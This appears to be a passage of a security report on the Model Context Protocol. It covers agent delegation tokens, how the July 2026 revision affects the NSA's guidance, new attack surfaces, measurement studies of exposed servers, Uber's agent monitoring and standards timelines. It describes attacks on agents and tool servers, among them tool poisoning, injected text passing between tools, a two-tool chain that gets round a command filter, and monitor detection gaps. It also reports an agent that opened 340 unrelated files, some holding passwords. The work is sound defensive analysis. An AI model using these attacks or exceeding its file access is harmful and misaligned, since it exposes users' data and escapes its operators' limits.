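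Darinor recommends token exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in January 2020. An agent gives an authorization server the token it holds and receives a new one that names both the user and the agent. Simplified, the booking agent's token might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "amira",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "travel-assistant" }
  },
  "aud": "calendar-server",
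  "scope": "calendar:add"
}
```

The first `sub` field names Amira, whose authority the agents use. The outer `act` field names the booking agent, which is making the call, and the inner one names the assistant that delegated the work. The scope allows the agent to add entries but not to read or delete them.

A calendar server could record all three names, but RFC 8693 treats the list of earlier agents as information only. Services must base their access decisions on the user and the current agent. A rule such as "no bookings that came through an unapproved assistant" would therefore need an agreement beyond the standard. The RFC also doesn't require each new token to have narrower permissions than the last. The authorization server has to enforce that, and when agents belong to different companies, there may be several such servers with different policies.

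The roadmap lists three other mechanisms alongside token exchange. With Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), a client signs each request with a private key, so a thief who copies the token but not the key can't use it. With workload identity federation, the cloud platform that runs an agent issues it a short-lived identity token, which replaces a stored API key. With the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), a company's central login system issues a signed statement about an employee, and the client exchanges it for an access token without a separate consent screen for every server. ID-JAG is the basis of Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional MCP extension that is already stable.

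| Mechanism | Who is acting? | For whom? | With what authority? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPoP | The holder of a particular key | Whoever the token names | Whatever the token allows | An agent under an attacker's influence still holds the key and can sign harmful requests |
| Workload identity federation | An agent on a known platform | Not shown by the platform's token alone | Set by the receiving service | How to connect the agent to an absent user |
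| ID-JAG | A known client application | An employee | Set by company policy and the receiving service | Users outside the company, and agents further down a chain |
| Token exchange | The current agent | The user | Can shrink at each step | Who enforces the chain, and how to cancel tokens already issued |

These mechanisms can work together. In Amira's case, the cloud platform could confirm the booking agent's identity, token exchange could add her name and a narrow scope, and DPoP could tie the resulting token to the agent's key. MCP doesn't yet define how to combine them, but its maintainers plan to do so with the IETF's working groups. ID-JAG is also still an IETF draft.

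None of the four fully solves the problem of withdrawing access while agents are working. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server, so they accept a cancelled token until it expires. Suppose tokens last ten minutes, the assistant receives one at 14:00, and Amira cancels the trip at 14:01. At 14:09, the booking agent exchanges the assistant's token for a new one that lasts until 14:19. Unless the authorization server checks for cancellations before the exchange, the booking agent can keep changing the calendar for 18 minutes after Amira cancelled the trip. RFC 8693 doesn't require a link between the two tokens, so cancelling the first may not cancel the second.

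An authorization server can shorten this period by refusing to exchange cancelled tokens and never letting a new token outlast the old one. The booking agent would then lose access by 14:10 at the latest. To cut it off immediately, the calendar server would have to check the token with the authorization server on every call. That would delay each request, and agents couldn't use the calendar whenever the authorization server was down. Even an immediate cut-off wouldn't cancel a flight the booking agent had already paid for, so the assistant would still need a way to learn that Amira had changed her mind and to undo what it could.

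## What happens to guidance when the protocol changes?

Every revision of MCP since the first has changed the authorization rules, and the July 2026 revision also changed how clients and servers exchange messages. Such changes can make published advice outdated, as happened with the NSA's MCP paper. The agency released the paper on 20 May 2026 and based it on the November 2025 revision. The next day, the protocol's maintainers locked the release candidate for the July revision, a near-final text for developers to test. The final version followed on 28 July, so the paper described the current protocol for 69 days.

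The Model Context Protocol maintainers published their plan for the change in December 2025, as they note in the release candidate's announcement. Alexander (2026) formally proposed removing sessions on 11 March, in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*. But the NSA had good reason to describe the November revision, because organisations were using it and the candidate could still change. Some details did change. For instance, the announcement's example labels an unfinished result `inputRequired`, while the final text uses `input_required`.

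### What the July revision changed

Under the November revision, a client had to open with a handshake, in which it and the server agreed on a protocol version and optional features. A remote server could then assign a session identifier, which the client attached to every later request. The handshake was mandatory, but the identifier was the server's choice, as Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, explains. The July revision removed both. For the weather request to a remote server, the two versions compare as follows:

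| Part of the exchange | 2025-11-25 | 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | The client sends `"method": "initialize"` with its version, name and capabilities, and confirms the server's reply | Nothing required |
| Headers of the call | `MCP-Protocol-Version: 2025-11-25` and, if the server assigned one, `Mcp-Session-Id: 1868a90c-3a3f-4f5b` | `MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28`, `Mcp-Method: tools/call` and `Mcp-Name: get_weather` |
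| Method in the body | `"method": "tools/call"` | `"method": "tools/call"` |
| Parameters in the body | `"name": "get_weather"`, `"arguments": {"location": "Seattle"}` | The same, plus a `_meta` block with the version, the client's capabilities and usually its name |

According to *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), MCP began with a desktop application communicating with a program on the same machine, where a lasting connection made sense. But large remote services run many copies of a server, so with sessions, each client had to keep returning to the same copy, or all copies had to share a record of the sessions. Any copy can now answer any request.

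Alexander adds that sessions never had an agreed meaning. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, most desktop applications kept one open from launch, and web clients typically opened one per page. A developer who stored a shopping basket in the session could not predict whether it would survive until the next call.

Explicit handles, such as the basket number that the model passes back, now do this job. They also let several agents add to one basket while each controls its own browser, which a single shared session could not do.

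Few servers depended on the old session mechanism. For Alexander's proposal, a language model classified a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers. Of their code repositories, 90% never used the session identifier, 6.3% mentioned it only in set-up code, and 3.7% used it for something that needed a replacement. Removing the mechanism therefore leaves most server code unchanged but affects any security guide with a chapter on sessions.

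The maintainers also deprecated three features, which means that they still work but developers should not add them to new software:

- **Roots** let a client tell a server which folders to work in. Developers can now pass folders as tool inputs or put them in the server's settings.
- **Sampling** let a server ask the client's model to generate text. A server should now contact a model provider directly.
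- **Logging** let a server send log messages to the client. Local servers can write to their error output, and others can use OpenTelemetry, an open system for recording what software does.

According to the Model Context Protocol register of deprecated features, the earliest revision that could remove Roots is the first one on or after 28 July 2027. Sessions had no such transition period. Servers that rely on sessions can stay on the November revision, and clients can support both that revision and the new one. Many organisations will probably run old and new servers together for some time, and the NSA's session advice still applies to the old ones.

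### How the NSA's advice holds up

The NSA wrote that it had designed its guidance to stay relevant as MCP evolved, and most of it has. Of the paper's eight concerns and nine recommendations, 12 still apply as written and five need to be restated in the protocol's new terms. The protocol revision made one claim in the executive summary outdated, and five risks are missing from the paper.

| Status | Concern or recommendation | Position after the July revision |
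|---|---|---|
| Still valid | Concern: unsafe handling of structured data | Results can now contain any JSON value, so there is more to check |
| Still valid | Concern: weak approval | A trusted server can still change its tools |
| Still valid | Concern: poor configuration | Someone can still reuse a harmless server for sensitive data |
| Still valid | Concern: inconsistent behaviour | Models still interpret the same context differently |
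| Still valid | Concern: exhaustion of resources | The Tasks extension adds long jobs that cost a client little to start |
| Still valid | Recommendation: choose maintained projects | A maintained project should also move to the new revision |
| Still valid | Recommendation: separate trust levels | This does not depend on the message format |
| Still valid | Recommendation: validate inputs | Schemas can now refer to other schemas, and software must not fetch external ones automatically |
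| Still valid | Recommendation: restrict and sandbox tools | The operating system enforces the limits |
| Still valid | Recommendation: filter output | Injected text can still pass from one tool to the next |
| Still valid | Recommendation: log every call | Exact inputs now include handles, some of which work like keys |
| Still valid | Recommendation: track and patch vulnerabilities | The inventory should record each server's revision |
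| Needs translation | Concern: access control | Check identity on every request instead of tying it to a session |
| Needs translation | Concern: tokens and sessions | Protect tokens and handles |
| Needs translation | Concern: missing audit logs | Connect records by trace identifier instead of session |
| Needs translation | Recommendation: sign messages | Apply time limits and replay protection to each request |
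| Needs translation | Recommendation: scan for servers | Recognise servers that no longer accept the handshake |
| Overtaken | Claim: MCP often expects servers to query clients | Servers can no longer start a request |
| Missing | State that the client stores for the server | A client could alter it |
| Missing | Conflict between headers and body | A gateway and a server could act on different values |
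| Missing | Forged metadata | A server might trust what a client writes about itself |
| Missing | Secrets in headers | Proxies and logs could expose them |
| Missing | Server-supplied interfaces | A panel inside the host could deceive the user |

Guidance on sandboxes and input checks still applies after the protocol changes, because both limit what a program does, however the request reaches it. A tool that passes a file name to the shell without checking it is equally dangerous under both revisions.

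The session advice needs more updating. The NSA warns that someone who hijacks a session can impersonate a client. A server on the new revision has no session identifier to steal, but an attacker may still obtain an access token or a handle. The equivalent advice is to verify the token on every request and confirm that the handle belongs to the token's user.

Logs need a similar change. The NSA wants investigators to be able to follow a sequence of actions across sessions. The July revision standardizes the names of the trace identifiers in `_meta`, so investigators can use one identifier to connect records of a call from the host through the server to any service behind it. But the client supplies the identifier, so it does not prove who made the call.

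The NSA's concern about repeated operations has become more pressing. An operation is idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Reading a file is idempotent, but making a payment usually isn't. The NSA notes that MCP does not enforce this property. Suppose a server pays an invoice and the connection breaks before its reply arrives:

1. The November revision allowed a client to reconnect and collect the missed reply, if the server supported this.
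2. The July revision removed that option. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the client must send the call again as a new request with a new identifier.
3. The server must treat the broken connection as a cancellation, but by then it has already made the payment.
4. Unless the server recognises the invoice number, it pays again.

TinyFish points out that retries now also occur in normal use, because a client answers a server's question by repeating the original call.

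The NSA wrote that Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers often query clients, which reverses a familiar pattern and creates new routes for attack. The protocol has since changed so that servers can ask for information only in reply to a client's call. A compromised server therefore can't interrupt a user who hasn't asked it for anything.

The end of Roots has caused some unnecessary alarm. According to the Model Context Protocol deprecation proposal, Roots were only informational, and servers did not have to respect them. Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, argues that Roots enforced limits on file access and that deprecating them removes this protection. Pik describes an agent that had to write a usage report and opened 340 other files, including some that held passwords. A sandbox could have blocked those files under either revision. Pik works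 for Backslash Security, which sells software that monitors agents on employees' machines.

### Risks that came with the revision

Security companies began to list new risks before the revision was final. The fullest account is *The New MCP Specification*, by three Akamai researchers, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri. SC Media covered it on 25 June 2026 in *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers*. Akamai sells protection for web services. The researchers describe possible attacks, not incidents.

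#### State held by the client

Anyone who can read or insert a handle in a conversation can exploit it, as Kale (2026) warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, but only if the server accepts the handle without checking the user, which MCP's security page forbids. Session identifiers had the same weakness. Alexander notes that the official Python kit looked up a session by its identifier alone, without checking that the same user had created it. Handles leak more easily, though, because they appear in chat logs and in prompts passed between agents.

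A server without a login has no user to check, so Alexander recommends that its handles contain at least 128 bits of randomness and expire. This advice isn't binding, and because the protocol treats a handle as ordinary text, software can't automatically tell which values need protection.

A server may also save the state of its unfinished work in a field called `requestState`, which the client stores and returns with the user's answer. The release candidate's announcement gives an example in which a server asks whether to delete three files. The state in that example is encoded in Base64, which anyone can decode, and contains a step number and the file names a, b and c. A dishonest client could replace the names after the user approves the deletion.

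The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* says servers MUST treat the state a client returns as input under an attacker's control. If changing that state could affect access or the server's decisions, servers MUST protect it, for example with a code computed from a secret key, and reject it if the check fails. They SHOULD also tie it to the user, the original request and a short expiry time. A client could still use valid state twice, so a server that redeems vouchers needs to record which ones it has already accepted.

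The Python and TypeScript kits give developers different amounts of help with protecting state. The Python kit has a component that seals outgoing state and checks what comes back, according to the Model Context Protocol's *request_state*. The Model Context Protocol project's beta documentation for the TypeScript kit describes the same protection as opt-in, so a developer who overlooks it may break a MUST rule.

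#### Conflicts between headers and body

A gateway can now check a call by its headers alone, so an attacker could put the permitted tool `get_weather` in the header and `execute_sql` in the body. If the gateway read only the header and the server read only the body, the database command would run.

Under the Model Context Protocol transport rules, a server that reads the request body MUST compare it with the headers and reject the request if they don't match. Earlier revisions had no such rule, so a gateway that relies on the headers SHOULD also reject requests that specify an older protocol version or none. The protection still depends on the server making the comparison. An organisation that doesn't control the server can have its gateway read the body too, but then it loses the convenience the headers were meant to provide.

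#### Injected metadata

Zavodchik and colleagues give the example of a client that adds `"tenant": "admin"` and `"authenticated": true` to the `_meta` block. A server that trusted these fields could send the client another customer's data. Some kits already put trace identifiers in `_meta`, so the risk is not entirely new, but every request now includes the block and developers may come to rely on it.

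The specification has only partial safeguards. The version in `_meta` must match the header, and servers should not base security decisions on the client's name, but the transport rules have no check for extra fields that a client invents. A server can avoid the problem by taking the user's identity from the verified token and looking up that user's permissions in its own records.

#### Secrets copied into headers

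A server's author can mark a tool input with `x-mcp-header`, and the client must then copy the input's value into a header. A database company might mark the region, so its network can send each query to the right data centre. If the author marked a password by mistake, every proxy and logging system on the route could record it.

The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the feature says authors SHOULD NOT mark passwords, keys, tokens or personal data. It also warns that Base64 does not hide a value. A conforming client has to copy whatever the author marked, so its user depends on the author's judgement. A reviewer can look for these marks in the tool's definition before approving the tool.

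#### Interfaces inside the host

MCP Apps is an optional extension that lets a server supply an interactive panel, such as a form or a chart, for the host to display in the conversation. An attacker might use one of the server's tools to store a harmful script, which would run when another user opened the panel. A malicious server could also display a copy of the host's login window and collect the user's password.

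The Model Context Protocol (2025) proposal for the extension included three safeguards: the host displays the panel in a sandboxed frame with restricted permissions, it can review the panel's template in advance, and all messages between the panel and the host can be audited. An app must also declare every web address it contacts, according to the Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS*. This should stop a script planted in a legitimate server's panel from sending data to an undeclared site, but a malicious server can declare its own address. None of these measures prevents a panel from showing a convincing fake login window. A host could reduce that risk by labelling each panel with the server's name and never asking for passwords in the part of the screen where panels appear.

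### How long guidance stays current

| Revision | Next revision | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | 2025-03-26 | 141 |
| 2025-03-26 | 2025-06-18 | 84 |
| 2025-06-18 | 2025-11-25 | 160 |
| 2025-11-25 | 2026-07-28 | 245 |

Protocol revisions are about 158 days apart on average, so two or three would appear during a year spent writing a document. Going by the actual dates, the number ranges from one to three, depending on when the work began. A team that started on 1 December 2024 and finished a year later would have seen three. A team that started on 1 July 2025 and also took a year would have seen only one, but the July 2026 revision would have replaced that one four weeks after the document was published.

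What the revisions change matters more for guidance than how many there are. The March 2025 revision introduced batching, which let a client combine several messages in one, and the June revision removed it, according to the Model Context Protocol policy on retiring features. Advice on securing batches would have been current for only 84 days, while the advice to sandbox a local server still applies after all five revisions.

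The Coalition for Secure AI approved its MCP paper in January 2026, and the July revision of the protocol affected much of it. In the Coalition's issue tracker, imolloy's post *Update MCP Security Whitepaper for 2026-07-28* lists 14 updates, including new advice on sessions, headers, caching and MCP Apps. It doesn't name anyone as responsible for the work. Until the Coalition makes these changes, readers have to work out for themselves how the paper applies to the revised protocol, which is probably hardest for those who most need a guide.

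On 3 September 2026, Granados still described 2026-07-28 as the latest version of MCP. The project keeps a working draft of the specification online. If the next revision comes after an average gap, it would appear in early January 2027. If the gap is as long as the last one, it would appear at the end of March. Four gaps are too few for a reliable forecast, but a team that starts a document now and takes a year to write it will probably have to revise it before publication.

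## Do deployed MCP servers follow the guidance?

Many deployed MCP servers don't follow the guidance, particularly on authentication, although automated scanners exaggerate how many have flaws in their code. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who contact remote servers or read published source code. Neither method covers servers inside company networks, and published code doesn't always belong to a running server. API Evangelist, a research site on software interfaces, found MCP material for 3,060 providers, but only 672 of them offered a reachable server. In 1,879 cases no server existed, and API Evangelist had derived the list of tools itself.

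### Which revision servers and clients use

The revision a server supports is the most direct measure of how far practice trails the specification. For *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 random remote servers from the official MCP registry, a public catalogue, and contacted each on 24 October and 24 November. They sent both the July revision's discovery request and the older `initialize` handshake, without using credentials or calling any tools.

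| Response | 24 October | 24 November |
|---|---|---|
| Older revisions only | 499 | 400 |
| Older revisions and July revision | 98 | 123 |
| July revision only | 29 | 26 |
| Authentication required | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Other | 42 | 57 |

Of the 549 servers whose revision was readable in November, 400 (72.9%) used only revisions older than July's, down from 79.7% in October. Only part of this drop came from servers adding the July revision. Connections to one host failed in November, which removed 46 old-revision servers from the count. Of the 422 old-revision servers that remained readable, 27 had added the July revision, and 16 of those were under a single domain. Excluding that domain, 2.7% of the old-revision servers added it within the month. Some of the 27 may already have supported it in October, since 17 of them had refused that month's discovery request for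 lack of credentials.

About four weeks after the July release, a preliminary study by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli found the new revision on only 3 of 188 servers. More than half of the later sample first appeared in the registry after that count, so new servers may explain much of the difference. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* described support from cloud platforms and tool vendors within days of the release. Large vendors may well have adopted the revision quickly while thousands of small servers stayed on older ones.

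The Model Context Protocol project has not set a date for retiring the old revisions. A client that supports only the July revision cannot connect to a server that supports only earlier ones. Wang and colleagues therefore advise clients that need to connect to a wide range of servers to keep the old handshake.

Scans from earlier in 2026 differ on which old revision is the most common. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* puts 89.4% of 12,520 services on the March 2025 revision. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* puts nearly all on the original November 2024 revision. The handshake probably explains the difference. Under the November 2025 revision of MCP, a server must answer with the version a client requests if it supports that version, so a scanner that requests an old version will get it back from every server that still supports it. Censys described the March 2025 revision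 as current, although two later ones were already out, so its scanner may well have requested that one.

Wang and colleagues requested the November 2025 revision. Of the 523 servers that accepted the handshake in November, 338 responded with that revision and 185 with an older one. If those 185 followed the negotiation rule, more than a third of the servers did not support a revision that was by then a year old.

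There appears to be no comparable count for clients. Anthropic announced in July that support was reaching its Claude products, but that does not show what share of clients in use have changed. The nearest figure is from August 2025, when Guo and colleagues found that 95 of 341 clients supported the HTTP transport that MCP had introduced five months earlier.

### Remote servers without authentication

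In July 2026, Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched 11 sources, including code repositories, server directories and internet scan databases. Padilla confirmed 640 live servers and tested 414 of them, of which 91.8% had no OAuth. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two search engines for internet-connected systems. They confirmed 7,973 live servers and sorted them by method:

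| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Padilla's figure is more than twice the 40.55% partly because it counts every server without OAuth, including those that require an API key. By that definition, the figure for Zhou and colleagues' servers would be 69.55%. Selection probably accounts for some of the remaining gap, since a tester without credentials can examine an open server more easily than a closed one. Bloomberry (2026), a data vendor, had tracked 1,412 servers by February and found that 38.7% required no authentication, which is close to Zhou and colleagues' 40.55%.

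Some scans can find only open servers. Censys acknowledges that its scanner could not have listed the tools of a server that properly required OAuth, so its count of 12,520 open services does not show what share of all servers are open. The same caution applies to *Exposing the Unseen*, Goldberg's earlier study for the security company Knostic. It checked 119 of 1,862 exposed servers by hand, and all 119 listed their tools to anyone.

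The number of known open servers has risen steeply since TrendAI's *MCP Security* counted 492 without client authentication or encryption. Better scanning explains part of the rise. Censys counted 12,520 services after four days of scanning and more than 21,000 eight days later.

Not every open server is dangerous. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues picked at random were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records. Censys, which did not call any tools, found one server that appeared to expose numerous API keys but suspects it was a decoy or a made-up test. Wiz called tools but avoided those that could change data. About 70% of the exposed servers it found listed their tools to an anonymous caller, about 42% returned real data, and about 10% exposed a sensitive system behind the server.

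### How the denominator changes a percentage

Zhou and colleagues also tested OAuth itself and found at least one flaw in every server they tested. They arrived at those servers as follows:

1. Of the 7,973 live servers, 2,428 used OAuth.
2. Of these, 1,118 advertised dynamic client registration, which the researchers needed for automated tests.
3. They removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that required no authentication after all, 573 that they could not test and 7 that behaved abnormally.
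4. They tested the remaining 119 and found 325 flaws.

| Denominator | Servers | Share with a flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 119 | 100% |
| Advertised dynamic registration | 1,118 | 10.6% |
| Used OAuth | 2,428 | 4.9% |
| All live servers | 7,973 | 1.5% |

The three lower percentages treat every untested server as flawless, so they are not estimates of the true rate. The 100% can't be generalized to all OAuth servers either, because the servers that the researchers could not test included 316 behind strict company access controls, which may be better protected. The researchers also selected servers that offered dynamic registration, and the most common problem, found in 96.6% of the tested servers, concerned that feature. Their result supports the narrower claim that flaws are nearly universal among OAuth servers that let unknown clients register and that an outsider can test.

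### Flaws in the code

Counts of code flaws depend heavily on the scanner. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, ran five scanners on the same 100 servers and tried to reproduce each reported flaw on an isolated machine:

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP, the researchers' own | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| A language model alone | 126 | 64 | 51% |
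| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| mcp-scanner, from Cisco | 2 | 0 | 0% |

SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports for a larger set of 10,121 servers. Several reports may describe the same flaw, so this total doesn't show what share of servers are vulnerable. The researchers collected the servers between April and July 2025, so the November 2026 paper describes a much earlier stage of MCP's growth.

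Their most useful finding for guidance is that some attacks need at least two tools. They confirmed such attacks in nine of the 100 servers. For example, a server might have one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but rejects dangerous ones such as `rm`, which deletes files. An attacker can use the first tool to write the forbidden command into a file and the second to run that file. Much of the guidance recommends checking each tool's inputs separately, which could miss this kind of attack.

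Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, took all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026 and scanned the code of the 14,353 for which it was available. Kraishan then checked 294 of the scanner's alerts by hand and used the results to correct the rate for each type of weakness:

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Network access without authentication | 9.57% | 6.83% |
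| Dependencies without a fixed version | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Unchecked outgoing requests | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 0.18% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Token passthrough | 0.68% | 0.54% |

The share of servers with at least one high-severity weakness fell from 11.1% to roughly 7.6%. One person did all the checking, so the corrections are uncertain. The 6.83% for open network access is far below the 40.55% that Zhou and colleagues measured, partly because the registry also includes local servers, which nobody can reach over the internet.

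In 2025, Hasan and colleagues reported in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* that 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers had general vulnerabilities. Kraishan found a similar rate, 7.6%, but the two studies counted different weaknesses with different scanners, so the similar figures do not show that the rate has stayed the same.

Figures that aren't corrected for false alarms can be far higher. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) collected 64,611 servers and found that existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were real. Scanner companies benefit from high counts, and researchers who build a scanner also benefit when it gets good results.

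Tests of live servers give firmer evidence. Padilla found 68 reportable vulnerabilities in the 414 tested servers, including ways to run an attacker's database commands. At most about 16% of the servers were vulnerable, since some may have had more than one of these flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers only 24 validated vulnerabilities, 14 of them critical. That is surely an undercount, because such a dataset includes only flaws that somebody has found and reported, and people have more reason to report severe ones.

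### Suspicious tool definitions

Much of the guidance covers tool poisoning, but Kraishan's scanner found no case of it among the 14,353 servers. The scanner looked for poisoning in tool definitions, which it could extract from the code of only 4,238 of 13,051 repositories. With no cases in 4,238, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 0.09%, compared with 0.03% for the full 14,353, so obvious poisoning is rare in the registry by either calculation.

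Disguised instructions could still escape a scanner that searches for known patterns. For *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 types of attack, and the scanner mcp-scan detected four of them. All four had poisoned tool descriptions, so the scanner missed every attack that used another part of the server.

Live scans have added little so far. In June 2025, Sohail could examine the tools of only seven open servers, too few to estimate a rate (*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, 2026). Censys found one server with openly malicious definitions, Complete-Malicious-MCP-Server, but it was apparently a demonstration.

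### Abandoned and changing servers

Of the 17,190 registry servers listed with a GitHub repository, 2,548 (about 15%) linked to one that Kraishan could no longer find. Most of the remaining repositories were active, and the median one had last changed 16 days before the count.

Running servers disappear at very different rates depending on where researchers look. Padilla found that 41.6% of 464 confirmed servers had disappeared three days later. In the registry sample, 85 of the 960 servers that Wang and colleagues could reach in October were unreachable a month later, and 47 of those were on one failed host. Padilla's wider search probably included more short-lived experiments.

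The NSA recommends choosing maintained projects, but Kraishan found no clear link between recent maintenance and fewer high-severity weaknesses. Popularity on GitHub was also a weak guide. Maintenance still matters because nobody will fix flaws reported in an abandoned project.

Maintained servers also change, often without notice. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases, the server's address moved to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but an installed client would receive no warning if one were a rug pull. The registry does not store tool definitions, so clients cannot use it to detect changes to them.

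### Evidence from companies

Wiz, which sells cloud security software, found MCP in 80% of cloud environments. About one in six of those, or about 13% of all the environments, had at least one exposed server. This figure does not show how companies supervise their agents.

In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed account from Uber, where most of them worked. Over ten months, Uber's monitoring system grew to cover more than 7,200 computers and over 10,000 agent sessions a day. Every hour, it reads the logs that coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code keep on each computer. These logs include the user's prompt and the agent's reasoning, which a gateway would largely miss. One model screens every session, and another examines the suspicious ones, using the tool's source code and company policy.

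Uber's analysts judged 49% of the alerts they reviewed to be false. They found that 34% were real problems and 17% were real but harmless, mainly because Uber's own security testers had caused them. The most common real problem was a password or key that had accidentally left the company's network. The system found hundreds of these leaks, more than staff could handle by hand, and often detected them only after the secret was outside.

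Uber then added a check that searches each prompt for secrets before the agent receives it. Of the 212 credentials the check flagged, 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%, but this figure does not measure how many secrets the check missed. The check uses fixed patterns, which suit keys and passwords because many have a recognisable form.

The monitoring system did less well against attacks. In a benchmark that Uber built from its own experience, it detected 28 of 42 attacks, but only one of the five that abused permissions. It raised no false alarms on the benchmark's 260 harmless tasks, but in daily use, long sessions with large amounts of code often triggered them. A company that chose a detector by its benchmark score could therefore badly underestimate how many staff it would need to review alerts.

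Uber's logging combines conflicting advice from the published guidance. The company records full prompts and tool calls, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends, but removes secrets where possible and lets only security staff read the records. It keeps them for 13 months.

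## Why do formal standards take longer than the tools?

Two years after MCP's release, no recognised standards body appears to have published a formal standard for connecting agents to tools. These bodies are slow partly because they deliberately give people outside the drafting group time to find mistakes and object. Their procedures explain only part of the delay.

### How a standard is made

ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards bodies, jointly write international standards for information technology. The IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards, is open to any individual. NIST, a US government agency, mostly publishes guidelines rather than formal standards, but it drafts them in similar stages.

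| Stage | Purpose | ISO/IEC | IETF | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Confirm that people need the document and will work on it | National bodies vote, and at least four or five must supply experts | A working group adopts somebody's draft | Staff publish a concept paper or ask for information |
| Drafting | Bring in expertise and find ambiguities | An expert group writes successive drafts | The group revises the draft on a public mailing list | Staff and invited authors write a draft |
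| Comment | Let outsiders find mistakes before products depend on the text | National bodies have 12 weeks to comment and vote | Anyone can object during a last call of two weeks or more | Anyone can comment, often for one or two months |
| Consensus | Prevent one company or country from imposing its design | Two-thirds of participating members must approve, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | The chairs judge whether there is "rough consensus", and a steering group approves the text | NIST decides how to respond, without a vote |
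| Publication | Give buyers, auditors and lawmakers a fixed text to cite | A standard, which members review at least every five years | A numbered RFC, which the IETF never edits afterwards | A final report or guideline |

The European bodies CEN and CENELEC follow steps similar to ISO's. When an EU law relies on one of their standards, the European Commission also checks the text and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law.

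ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, so one proposed on the day of MCP's release would be published around November 2027. The IETF has no fixed timetable, and its OAuth standards have often taken longer. Its working group took from December 2014 to January 2020 to get token exchange from first draft to final text, and from April 2020 to September 2023 to do the same for DPoP. The group released its first draft of OAuth 2.1 in July 2020, and MCP's July 2026 revision still cites OAuth 2.1 as a draft.

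The defence against the mix-up attack shows both the drawback and the value of this process. Three researchers at the University of Trier, Fett, Küsters and Schmitz, described the attack in January 2016, but the IETF didn't publish RFC 9207, which defines the `iss` field, until March 2022. Developers had to rely on workarounds for those six years. But when MCP's maintainers addressed the same attack in 2026, they could refer to RFC 9207, which some authorization servers already supported.

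ISO and IEC also have a faster route, which lets approved organisations submit an existing specification directly for a vote. The Linux Foundation, which hosts MCP's governing foundation, has used this route for SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software. SPDX version 2.2.1 became an international standard in 2021. When the SPDX project released version 3.0 in 2024, the international standard still described version 2.2.1. MCP's maintainers could probably get a revision through the same procedure, but it might be out of date by the time of the vote.

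### NIST's work on agents

NIST has done the most visible government work on agent security. Its first step in 2026 was a request for information issued by CAISI, its centre for AI standards. NIST published the formal notice on 8 January (NIST, 2026) and announced the request on 12 January (NIST, 2026), with comments due by 9 March. According to CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems*, the request covered threats specific to agents, ways to limit and monitor an agent's access, and how to measure an agent's security. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive replies.

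On 5 February, another part of NIST released a concept paper on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. MCP is first on its list of relevant standards. Much of the paper consists of questions, such as how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to link an agent's identity to the person who approved an action. The project would begin with agents inside an organisation and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

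The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk on 10 November. The description still called the project "planned" nine months after the concept paper.

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. On the initiative's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises voluntary guidelines that will inform industry-led standards. It does not plan to write the formal standards itself. An international standard based on those guidelines would still have to go through its own drafting and voting.

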